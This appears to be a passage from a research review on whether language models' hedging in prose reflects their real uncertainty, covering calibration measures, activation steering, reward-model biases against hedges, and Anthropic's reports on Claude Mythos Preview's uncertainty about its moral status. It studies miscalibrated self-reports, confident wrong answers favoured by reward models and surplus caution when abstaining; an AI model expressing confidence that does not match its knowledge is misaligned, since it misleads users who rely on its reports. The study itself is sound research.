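Sensitivity to the audience is therefore weak evidence about which stage of training taught the hedge. Researchers can still use it to estimate how much of a gap between formats is due to politeness, if they collect both prose and numerical confidence for the same answers in each social setting. Suppose a model's prose suggests 70% confidence when it answers a friend and 55% when it answers a boss, while its stated numbers are 90% and 89%. The gap is 20 points with the friend and 34 with the boss, so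 changing the listener adds 14 points. The other 20 could include ordinary politeness between friends, a habit from post-training or a stated number that is too high.

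## Whether hedges follow the model's uncertainty

If hedging is only a style, unrelated to uncertainty, a model should hedge equally often on questions that are easy and hard for it, and on right and wrong answers. Researchers can test both predictions without knowing anything about the model's training. They usually compare hedging with errors or with disagreement among repeated answers to the same question. Disagreement is the more direct test of uncertainty, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

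A simple model helps to interpret the results:

hedging = a + b × uncertainty

Hedging here means the doubt that the wording conveys, from 0 for a flat assertion to 1 for complete doubt. The model's uncertainty also runs from 0 to 1. The surplus, a, is the amount of hedging when uncertainty is 0. The slope, b, is the rate at which hedging increases with uncertainty.

| Kind of hedging | Doubt expressed when certain | Doubt expressed at an uncertainty of 0.6 |
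|---|---|---|
| Faithful (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Empty style (a = 0.3, b = 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Surplus with tracking (a = 0.3, b = 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A model with both a surplus and a slope would hedge about Canberra even when certain of the answer, but its hedges would still be informative because it would hedge more on harder questions. Correlations and AUROC can't detect the surplus, because adding 0.3 to every answer's hedging score doesn't change the differences between answers. A clearly positive result on either measure is therefore evidence against hedging that is unrelated to uncertainty, but the model could still be adding the same amount of extra hedging to every answer.

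### Turning words into numbers

To estimate a surplus or a slope, researchers first have to decide how much doubt a phrase conveys, and one way is to ask people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected ratings of whole sentences, because earlier work had relied on a list of only 18 phrases. Four language models wrote 40,000 answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, the lowest of which was a refusal. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. The researchers then dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from reliable raters' average for that confidence level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings each.

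Asking people about every new answer would be slow, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict the ratings. This mapper had a mean squared error of 51 on the 1,622 sentences, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, using the scoring prompt of Yona and colleagues, had a typical error of about 17 points. The comparison favors any method that predicts the average reader, because the filter had removed most of the disagreement among raters. The researchers note that either 30% or 70% is a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

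Many studies use a large language model to judge how confident an answer sounds. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether models read probability words as people do. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of human readers. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher probabilities than people for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

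A judge model may therefore rate a hedge as more confident than a human reader would. Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models assigned the same expression a higher confidence number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. A judge that can produce the right answer may assign a wrong answer less confidence than its wording expresses, which would make hedges seem to follow errors more closely than they do. A small mapper probably has less of this problem because it has learned fewer facts.

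Petridis and colleagues also had each model convert a number into a word and, in a separate request, the word back into a number. The strongest models were consistent in both directions, while a few others did no better than chance. But a model that converts "possible" to 51% may still use the word only with answers it would repeat nine times out of ten. A third way to score hedges avoids this problem by measuring how confident the model is when it uses a word, regardless of what readers think the word means.

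The choice of method can change the conclusion. Suppose a model writes "probably" when 95% of its samples agree and "possibly" when 70% agree, while readers take these words to mean 70% and 40%. The model understates its confidence by 25 and 30 points under human norms. It makes no error under its own usage, and anyone who learned its vocabulary could recover its uncertainty exactly. Fitting the linear model to the human readings gives a slope of 1.2 and a surplus of 0.24, so a consistent private scale can look like excessive caution. Human norms are still the right standard for judging whether a hedge informs a user, but the model's own usage is the better standard for judging whether the hedge is empty.

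### Decisiveness against sampling agreement

Yona and colleagues were the first to measure the gap between how decisive an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. Their score for a single answer is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − sampling agreement|.

Models give many answers that stay consistent across samples, and these would dominate a simple average. Yona and colleagues therefore divided the answers into ten bands by how much the samples agreed and gave each band equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, since it is faithful when its samples agree and increasingly unfaithful as they diverge.

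With a plain prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They never hedged, so they showed neither excess hedging nor any change in hedging with uncertainty. Instructing the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about people and things that were often obscure. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions when the prompt included worked examples, and most other combinations stayed close to 0.5. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with agreement among sampled answers. The models sometimes hedged when their sampled answers agreed and sometimes answered decisively when they didn't.

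The weak correlation is more informative than the scores. A model that always sounded 50% sure would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, even though its hedges would carry no information. The score combines surplus and slope in one number, so a higher score does not always mean that the hedges follow the model's uncertainty more closely.

Later work found that some models do much better when prompted to hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* used its mapper to score ten models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for five of the models, with a refusal counted as zero confidence.

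| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On plain questions, six of the ten models had AUROCs within 0.03 of chance. This could happen if their hedges were a style unrelated to their uncertainty, or if they hardly ever hedged. The calibration results favor the second explanation. Telling the models to hedge lowered the ECE of all ten, so their plain answers had probably expressed too little doubt. It also raised all ten AUROCs, so the models had some information about their likely errors that their plain answers left out. Some of this information appears as refusals, however, so the AUROC doesn't measure hedges alone.

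Which format is more reliable depends on the model. For GPT-5, the stated number identifies errors far better than the hedges do. For Claude Sonnet 4, the reverse is true, and the stated number identifies errors no better than guessing.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and used Llama 4 Maverick to judge their hedges. The hedges that models were asked to give were better calibrated (lower ECE) than stated numbers or token probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher AUROC). Terranova and colleagues had found letter probabilities to be the best calibrated, but Tao and colleagues used a different measure, averaging token probabilities over the whole reply, including the reasoning.

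Hedges did well in this study partly because of a readout error. The smallest models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of confidence. The judge tended to score such replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The AUROC was high because models that fail to follow a format also tend to answer incorrectly, not because they chose their hedges well. This explanation applies much less to models that follow instructions reliably.

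### Questions that have no answer

A cruder method is to count hedge words. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted them in the replies of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models to answerable questions and similar unanswerable ones, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" The post-trained 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.79 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.67 on answerable ones. A habit of hedging unrelated to uncertainty would not produce nearly three times as many hedge words on unanswerable questions, although the count doesn't correct for reply length.

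The base model showed almost the same pattern. It used 4.41 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.75 on answerable questions that it got wrong, compared with 4.79 and 1.92 for the post-trained version.

On ordinary questions, the hedges of the post-trained model were nearly useless. Across five collections, their average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.53. Tomani and colleagues compared this with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

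semantic entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of each meaning. Ten samples that all name Canberra have an entropy of 0, and an even split between Canberra and Sydney gives log 2, or about 0.69. Semantic entropy identified errors better than hedges did, with an average AUROC of 0.69. But it was worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, at 0.60 against 0.75 for hedge words.

The hedges in this model therefore seem to depend more on the kind of question than on the model's chance of being wrong. This produces cases where the formats disagree even though the hedge is right. Asked the color of Einstein's iPhone, a model could name the same color in nearly every sample and still be correct to express doubt in prose. A researcher who measured the model's real confidence by how often its samples agree would count that hedge as excessive.

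The newer studies described here compare hedging with errors or with agreement among sampled answers, not with whether a question has an answer, so they don't show whether current models have the same difference.

### Reading each hedge by the model's own usage

Models might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 11 datasets with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families. Liu and Cohan told the models to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. They measured sampling agreement for every sentence and defined the value of a hedge, such as "I think", as the average agreement of all the sentences in which the model used it. They left out hedges that appeared fewer than ten times and treated "no hedge" as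 an expression with its own value.

They used seven measures to see how stable and how distinct these values were.

| Measure | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error in predicting a sentence's agreement from its hedge, within one dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error with values taken from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one hedge's value across datasets (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
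| Variation among different hedges within one dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation of the hedges' values between datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of the values with accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation of the values with the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The small errors within a dataset may not show good tracking, because the values of different hedges are also close together. If the average value is 0.8, a variation of 0.2 means that the values typically differ from it by only 0.16. A researcher could then predict a sentence's agreement fairly well by ignoring the hedge and using the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has both the lowest error and the joint lowest variation among hedges, at 0.08 each.

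The rank correlations suggest that models keep their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of the correlation comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more reliable signal than which hedge it contains.

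Larger models generally used hedges more consistently across datasets, but their hedges were no more distinct from one another. Liu and Cohan rechecked five models after raising the minimum number of times a hedge had to appear from 10 to 100, and the overall pattern did not change. They also tried a prompt stating that the model has good access to its own uncertainty, which had improved faithfulness as judged by human readings of hedges in earlier work. The prompt reduced the variation among hedges in all four models tested, in one case from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt that makes hedges sound more appropriate to people can therefore make them less distinct in the model's own usage.

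One result suggests that models hedge more than their uncertainty warrants. The gap between a hedge's value and the confidence people read into it tended to be largest for hedges with high values. When a model's samples nearly all agree, a large gap can only mean that the wording sounds less sure than the model is. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these hedges automatically. The result would also fit a model that uses hedges on its own private scale, although the instability across datasets makes a consistent scale unlikely.

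Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't apply even their own scale consistently. The variation in values across datasets is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model with one fixed rule would also produce it. Suppose a model is either sure of an answer, with an agreement of 1, or unsure, with an agreement of 0.5. It always writes "perhaps" on 20% of its sure answers and 60% of its unsure ones. On an easy dataset, where it is unsure of one answer in five, "perhaps" has a value of 0.79. On a harder one, where it is unsure of four in five, the value is 0.54. This would also explain why the values often rise with accuracy.

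I find the small differences between hedges within a dataset more convincing, because difficulty can't explain them as easily. This result applies to short answers from post-trained models prompted to hedge. Models may choose their words differently in long answers or without such a prompt.

### Steering the wording

Researchers can't tell from correlations whether a model's internal uncertainty causes its hedges. They can get closer by changing the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They look for a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, along which the activations differ between two kinds of text. Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model writes is called steering.

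Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used steering to change how much doubt a model expresses. They averaged a model's activations over the questions it answered with the most expressed doubt, did the same for those it answered with the least, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made their answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

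In the linear model, adding the same amount of this direction to every answer mainly raises the surplus. Ji and colleagues also varied the amount for answers that a detector flagged as likely to be wrong, adding more the further the model's semantic entropy exceeded its expressed doubt. This should raise the slope, and the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy did rise, from 0.28 to 0.60 on average for Mistral-7B.

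The same intervention reduced the model's confident wrong answers from 46.9% to 29.1% of all replies. Of that 17.8-point drop, 11.5 points came from fewer wrong answers overall, mostly because the model refused more questions. The other 6.3 points came from answers that were still wrong but now hedged. Correct answers fell from 45.3% to 43.4%. In a check on another model, random directions of similar strength also reduced confident errors, but by much less.

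An intervention can therefore change a model's wording without retraining it, and post-training could add a constant surplus of hedging through a small shift along such a direction. But the subtraction may have captured some of the model's uncertainty along with its wording, because questions that receive heavily hedged answers also tend to be harder. The models had also all been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the direction existed beforehand.

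Ji and colleagues also found that a poor measure of uncertainty can make good hedging look excessive. When a model refuses a question in every sample, the refusals all mean the same thing, so its semantic entropy is close to zero while its expressed doubt is high. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between doubt and entropy was 0.05 on a set of questions where it refused 43%, and 0.59 on a set where it refused 5%. A researcher who looked only at the low correlation might conclude that the model's doubt didn't reflect uncertainty, when much of it came from questions the model consistently declined to answer.

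### Steering the confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed confidence instead of wording and measured whether the model answered or abstained. The experiment therefore doesn't include hedges in prose, but abstaining is another way to act on doubt.

Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. To find a direction for confidence, they compared correct answers where the best option was far more probable than abstaining with correct answers where the margin was small. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

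The intervention clearly changed the model's behavior. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it sounds because the software always picked the most probable option, so a large enough shift of probability away from abstaining is itself a decision to answer. The direction also came partly from the probability of abstaining, so it may reflect a willingness to answer as well as a belief about the answer.

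The study provides stronger evidence from confidence measured before the option to abstain existed. In GPT-4o, that earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The researchers then told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and estimated the threshold at which it would abstain half the time:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percentage points.

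If GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly, it would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold equaled its confidence. At 80% confidence, it instead reached that point at a threshold of about 46%, so it was 34 points more cautious than instructed. Its decisions strongly tracked its confidence but still showed surplus caution. A model that treats an error as much worse than an abstention would also behave this way, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether training produced the bias.

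The researchers also asked four models to describe their confidence in a previous answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels were worse than option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the labels and 58% in the option probabilities, and these predictions drew on largely different information.

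A label and a probability may disagree because they reflect different parts of the model's computation, without either being a mere habit. This possibility challenges the assumption that every format reports the same belief. How much a model's hedging changes with its uncertainty may also depend on which internal measure of uncertainty the researcher uses.

### How much surplus the results allow

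If hedging never falls as uncertainty rises, a model's surplus can't exceed its average hedging on right answers. Before steering, the four models in the main results of Ji and colleagues expressed an average doubt of 0.04 to 0.21 on right answers and 0.19 to 0.69 on wrong ones. The average was higher on wrong answers for every combination of model and question set. These figures don't fit a purely empty style of hedging, but they do fit a surplus of up to 0.21. Refusals probably account for much of the difference between right and wrong answers, because Ji and colleagues note that hedged answers without a refusal were rare.

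*Wrong with Confidence* supports the same conclusion. Its models hedged unprompted on 11.1% of their right answers, so they can have hedged automatically on at most about one factual answer in nine. Neither limit applies to questions of opinion, where *Demands Are All You Need* found most of the default hedging, because those questions have no right answers to use for the calculation. A large surplus of hedging is therefore still possible there.

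Errors in measuring uncertainty can also produce a surplus where none exists. Suppose a model's hedging matches its uncertainty exactly and its average uncertainty is 0.3, but 40% of the variance in measured uncertainty is random noise. The noise flattens the fitted slope from 1 to 0.6. The fitted line still passes through the point where hedging and measured uncertainty are both at their average of 0.3, so the surplus is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.12. Some noise of this kind is unavoidable with only ten or twenty samples per question.

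In a better test, researchers would select factual questions that a model answers the same way in a hundred samples, then ask them again with a plain prompt. If the model still hedged on 30% of them, measurement noise would be an unlikely explanation. Some of the hedges might be politeness, which researchers could check by changing the listener, and others might reflect doubts that sampling misses, as with Einstein's iPhone. Hedges that neither politeness nor such doubts explained would be good candidates for a habit, even in a model that hedges more when it is unsure.

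## Evidence on whether post-training produced the hedging

Even a hedge that doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty may come from pretraining text, so attributing it to post-training requires evidence of where it came from. The most direct test is to ask a model the same questions before and after post-training. If the base model answers "Canberra" and the finished assistant writes "it may be Canberra", post-training changed the wording. Researchers have seldom run this test on hedges in prose, and the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

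### Problems with before-and-after comparisons

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it has no single default rate of hedging. Suppose a base model hedges on 30% of questions when the prompt looks like a forum thread and on 2% when it looks like an encyclopedia, while the post-trained version hedges on 10%. A researcher would conclude that post-training cut hedging by two thirds if they used the forum prompt, or multiplied it by five if they used the encyclopedia prompt. Putting worked examples in the prompt gives the researcher more control, but the base model will also copy how much the examples hedge.

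Base models also follow formats badly. In the experiments described earlier, some gave usable replies to fewer than two questions in five. This also makes the weaker effect of scoring context in base models hard to interpret. Suppose that half the questions are easy, and that a base model hedges on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. If 40% of its replies to easy questions are usable but only 10% of its replies to hard ones, a researcher who counts only usable replies will measure a hedging rate of 18%. A post-trained model that also hedges on 30% of questions will then seem to have gained 12 percentage points of hedging from its training.

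Several training stages also separate a base model from an assistant. These include instruction tuning, preference training and, for some developers, training on material about the character the model should have. Some stages can increase hedging while others reduce it. The stages also change accuracy and reply length, and longer replies have more room for hedges.

In one of the few direct comparisons, Tomani and colleagues found nearly the same number of hedge words in base and post-trained versions of Llama 2. Studies that isolate a single stage of training, or examine what that stage rewards, are more informative.

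### Preference training that discourages hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a preference-trained model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and Llama 2 base models with their preference-trained chat versions. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to express certainty, and counted weakeners, such as "maybe", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain". The base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the preference-trained models used more strengtheners. Since instruction tuning had not reversed the balance in the GPT-3 family, preference training is the likelier cause of the reversal.

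However, a shift in balance from weakeners to strengtheners doesn't show that weakeners became rarer. Across nine deployed models, an average of 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained weakeners. If a base model had ignored most requests and used weakeners in 4% of its answers and strengtheners in 2%, post-training that produced these averages would have reversed the balance while more than tripling the share of answers with weakeners. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, but the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant used more weakeners.

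The researchers also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on 183 answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82 and answers with weakeners −1.86. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, using a rule that converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

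Under this reward model, a plain answer with the average score for its kind would beat an average weakened answer with a probability of 0.997 and an average strengthened one with a probability of 0.96. The reward model therefore gives plain statements higher scores, on average, than displays of confidence. Preference training with it should quite strongly discourage answers such as "I think it's Canberra".

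The preference data used to train the reward model show a much weaker bias against weakeners than the reward model does. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters may have rejected more hedged texts only because they preferred correct answers, since writers who are unsure are more often wrong.

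Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this ambiguity by holding the answer fixed. They gave five reward models questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each answer came in a direct version, "The answer is Canberra", and a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". Ideally, a reward model that is accurate on the subject would rank these answers in the order given by OpenAI's Model Spec, from a direct right answer down to a direct wrong one.

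All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Training with such a reward model can therefore favor a direct wrong answer over a hedged right one.

The five reward models are not fully independent, since one is the same OpenAssistant model and three others share a training method. But four are recent and perform well on a standard test of reward models, so an outdated model can't explain the whole result.

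Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. Much as Ji and colleagues did for steering, they took the difference between the average activations for hedged and direct answers as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. If h is the activation pattern for a new answer, the corrected pattern is

h′ = h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. After this correction, each reward model preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged wording where it had ranked them the other way around. The reward models therefore had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general dislike of hedging had hidden it.

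Preference training has a similar effect on stated confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two preference-trained models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Each model rated its confidence in answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained ones mostly used the top of the scale.

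To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to responses and tested which ones reward models chose. When two responses were identical, the reward models consistently chose the one with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the responses differed, attaching the high score to the worse one made the reward models choose it much more often.

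Leng and colleagues also ran their own preference training, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Accuracy generally improved, but the models' stated confidence scores became worse calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. No prompt in the standard training run included a request for a confidence score, so the training probably had few chances to reward high scores directly. The models may have learned a more general assurance that also raised their scores.

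Grading can also discourage admissions of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error and telling the model the value of t, so that answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is greater than t. The answer-or-pass test by Ghosh and colleagues used the same rule with t = 2/3.

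This argument applies more to abstaining than to hedging. A grader who checks only the final answer gives "I think it's Canberra" the same point as "Canberra". Such grading could produce a model that always guesses but still hedges in prose. The model would look decisive in a forced choice and unsure in conversation, and both could be appropriate to the format.

Most of this evidence makes it less likely that preference training taught a model to hedge. But it mostly concerns public reward models, while companies use their own data and can correct for known faults. Such corrections can go too far. For example, Fein and colleagues found that the older OpenAssistant model favored long answers, whereas some newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalized them. A developer trying to correct overconfidence could likewise produce too much hedging.

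### Preference training that multiplies hedges

The clearest evidence that preference training can add hedges comes from image descriptions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* examined the judgments used for training and the model before and after training.

The researchers changed the style of 96 LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about images without changing their claims. They added hedges, so "there is a dog" would become "there appears to be a dog". They also made each answer open with a phrase about the visual information in the image and added a harmless sentence at the end. Three AI judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the restyled answers average scores 0.17 to 0.20 points higher than the originals. The researchers made all the changes together, so the increase can't be attributed to the hedges alone.

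The researchers then examined a large set of preference pairs labeled by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794. Some of this difference could be because better descriptions also happened to be more cautious. When the researchers instead chose the response that shared more internal features with the image, the counts were nearly equal, with 3,032 hedges in the preferred responses and 2,977 in the rejected ones.

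Finally, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AI-labeled response pairs using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate reward model. The table compares the model's responses on three tests.

| Test | Hedges before | Hedges after | Responses with a hedge before | Responses with a hedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
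| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

On AMBER, "seems" and its variants rose from 82 occurrences to 315. The totals include words such as "slightly" and "relatively", which often describe size or degree rather than doubt. Variants of "appears", "seems", "possibly" and "likely" alone rose from 1,168 to 2,213 on AMBER, or about 90%. Longer responses could account for some of this increase, because the counts are not rates per word.

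This comparison better shows where hedging comes from than one between a base model and an assistant, because only one stage of training separates the two versions. Preference training clearly added hedges. But LLaVA-1.5-7B was already an instruction-tuned assistant, and 79% of its AMBER responses contained a hedge before preference training. Those earlier hedges could have come from instruction data or pretraining.

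Once 98% or 100% of responses contain a hedge, the presence of a hedge no longer distinguishes reliable responses from unreliable ones, though the number or placement of hedges still could. For example, a model that writes "there is a dog beside what appears to be a bicycle" may well be less sure of the bicycle than of the dog.

These results don't contradict the reward-model studies, because the hedges differ in kind. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the speaker's doubt, while "appears to be" can sound like careful observation. The tasks and the judges also differed. Researchers could find out which difference matters by adding both kinds of hedge to the same answers and having the same judges rate them. Until then, they need to establish even the direction of the effect separately for each kind of hedge.

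### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of hedging encouraged by a developer's training material comes from Anthropic's models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the model as writing "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic used influence functions to trace such statements to training data about the model's character.

In its simplest form, an influence function compares the small changes to the model's parameters that would make the output more likely with the changes that a little more training on one example would produce. If the two sets of changes point in similar directions, the example has a high influence score.

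The method will probably trace a statement of doubt about machine consciousness to texts on that subject, even if the model would have hedged without them, because texts on the same subject tend to affect the parameters in similar ways. Its estimates also concern small changes to individual examples, so they don't show what the model would say if Anthropic had removed all the material of that kind.

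Anthropic considers the link "relatively unsurprising", because the constitution it wrote for Claude raises these uncertainties explicitly. The link supports the claim that material Anthropic chose shaped the hedging, but it doesn't establish that the hedging began in post-training, because Anthropic uses the constitution at "various stages of the training process".

Anthropic also found signs that Mythos Preview was not simply repeating a script. Influence functions pointed to other kinds of data too, such as models explaining what they can do. The wording of its replies also varied more than that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 answered questions about its circumstances, 54% of its replies opened with the words "This is a question I", while no five-word sequence appeared in more than about 8% of Mythos Preview's replies. Varied wording makes memorization less likely, but training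 could still have produced the hedging, because a trained habit can vary in wording.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview around 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. In every interview, Mythos Preview said it was highly uncertain whether it was a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right. Its final summaries were often very long and were mostly qualifications on this point.

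The model's hedging about its moral status in every interview is weaker evidence of a habit than hedging on every factual question would be, because its moral status is the same in all the interviews and a sincere model would be equally uncertain each time. The length of the qualifications and their appearance in interviews that began with other subjects are better reasons to call the hedging excessive. Both fit Anthropic's judgment that the hedging was appropriate in itself but "overly performative" in some cases.

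After each interview, Mythos Preview rated its own uncertainty on a seven-point scale, and another model rated the uncertainty expressed in the text. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated, so the model generally expressed more uncertainty in the interviews where it also rated itself as more uncertain. A constant amount of excess hedging wouldn't change the correlation, though, and training could have shaped both the text and the self-ratings.

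In 83% of the interviews, the model warned that its reports about itself might be unreliable because they came from training. When interviewers asked why that was a concern, the model mentioned Anthropic's interest in what it says about itself in 96% of its explanations. The warning resembles the argument that training produced the hedging, but it isn't independent evidence for that argument. If the model learned in training to doubt its experience, it could also have learned this explanation of the doubt there.

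Eleos AI Research conducted 259 interviews of its own with two earlier versions of the model. When pressed about consciousness, the model usually gave a qualified yes, which can be consistent with its initial uncertainty. If the model assigned consciousness a probability of, say, 55%, it could honestly express uncertainty at first and answer yes later, because pressing for a definite answer resembles a forced choice. The yes would contradict the initial hedge only if it expressed near-certainty, and the qualification suggests that it did not.

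Pressure from the interviewer could also have produced the "yes" answer. Eleos found the model much less suggestible on these subjects than Claude Opus 4, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model also consistently asked to be made less likely to hedge. That request could reflect awareness of an unwanted habit or be another product of the same training.

### The debate over later Claude models

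Anthropic's statement that it "would like to avoid directly training the model to make assertions of this kind" doesn't settle whether training rewarded Claude's uncertainty or gave it persuasive reasons to be uncertain. The statement could be an admission that Anthropic had directly trained such assertions, or it could equally be a policy for the future.

Anthropic could come closer to an answer by training one version of a model on the reasons for uncertainty about machine consciousness, with no examples of an AI expressing that uncertainty, and another version on the examples without the reasons. If only the second version hedged, imitation would be the better explanation. If the first also hedged, and changed its answer when given a good counterargument, its hedging would look more like a position it holds for reasons.

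*Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* is more critical of a later model, arguing that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to respond to them. But it acknowledges that the cause is unknown, that several causes could have combined, and that Anthropic was investigating. If an answer seems rehearsed, that is a reason to look for relevant training data. Without such data, concluding that training produced the answer has the same weakness as the original inference, because both infer a cause from style.

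Later accounts still report hedging. A machine-generated commentary on the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, *System Card* (2026), quotes a statement that the model "hedges frequently" and commonly expresses uncertainty instead of taking a position. The commentary attributes this to RLHF, but the quoted statement doesn't establish that. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes frequent hedging and reluctance to take positions in the July model, "similar to other recent models".

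The habit's persistence is only weak evidence about its cause, because successive models share much of their pretraining data as well as their character training. Changes between models could be more revealing if Anthropic published what it had altered. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports signs in the Opus 4.8 assessment that Anthropic had tried to address problems with Opus 4.7 and had caused others. It also notes that people in different circumstances had very different experiences of Opus 4.8. A change in how much a model hedges could therefore come from differences in the interviews as well as in training.

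None of this shows that Claude hedges too much on factual questions. A reader would need separate evidence about factual hedges to judge whether a hedge about Canberra in a Claude reply is excessive.

### A gap that opens from the other side

Post-training can also create a disagreement between formats without changing the prose. Terranova and colleagues tested both base and instruction-tuned versions in their five model families. Tuning generally worsened the calibration of letter probabilities and sampling agreement, but it made both measures better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

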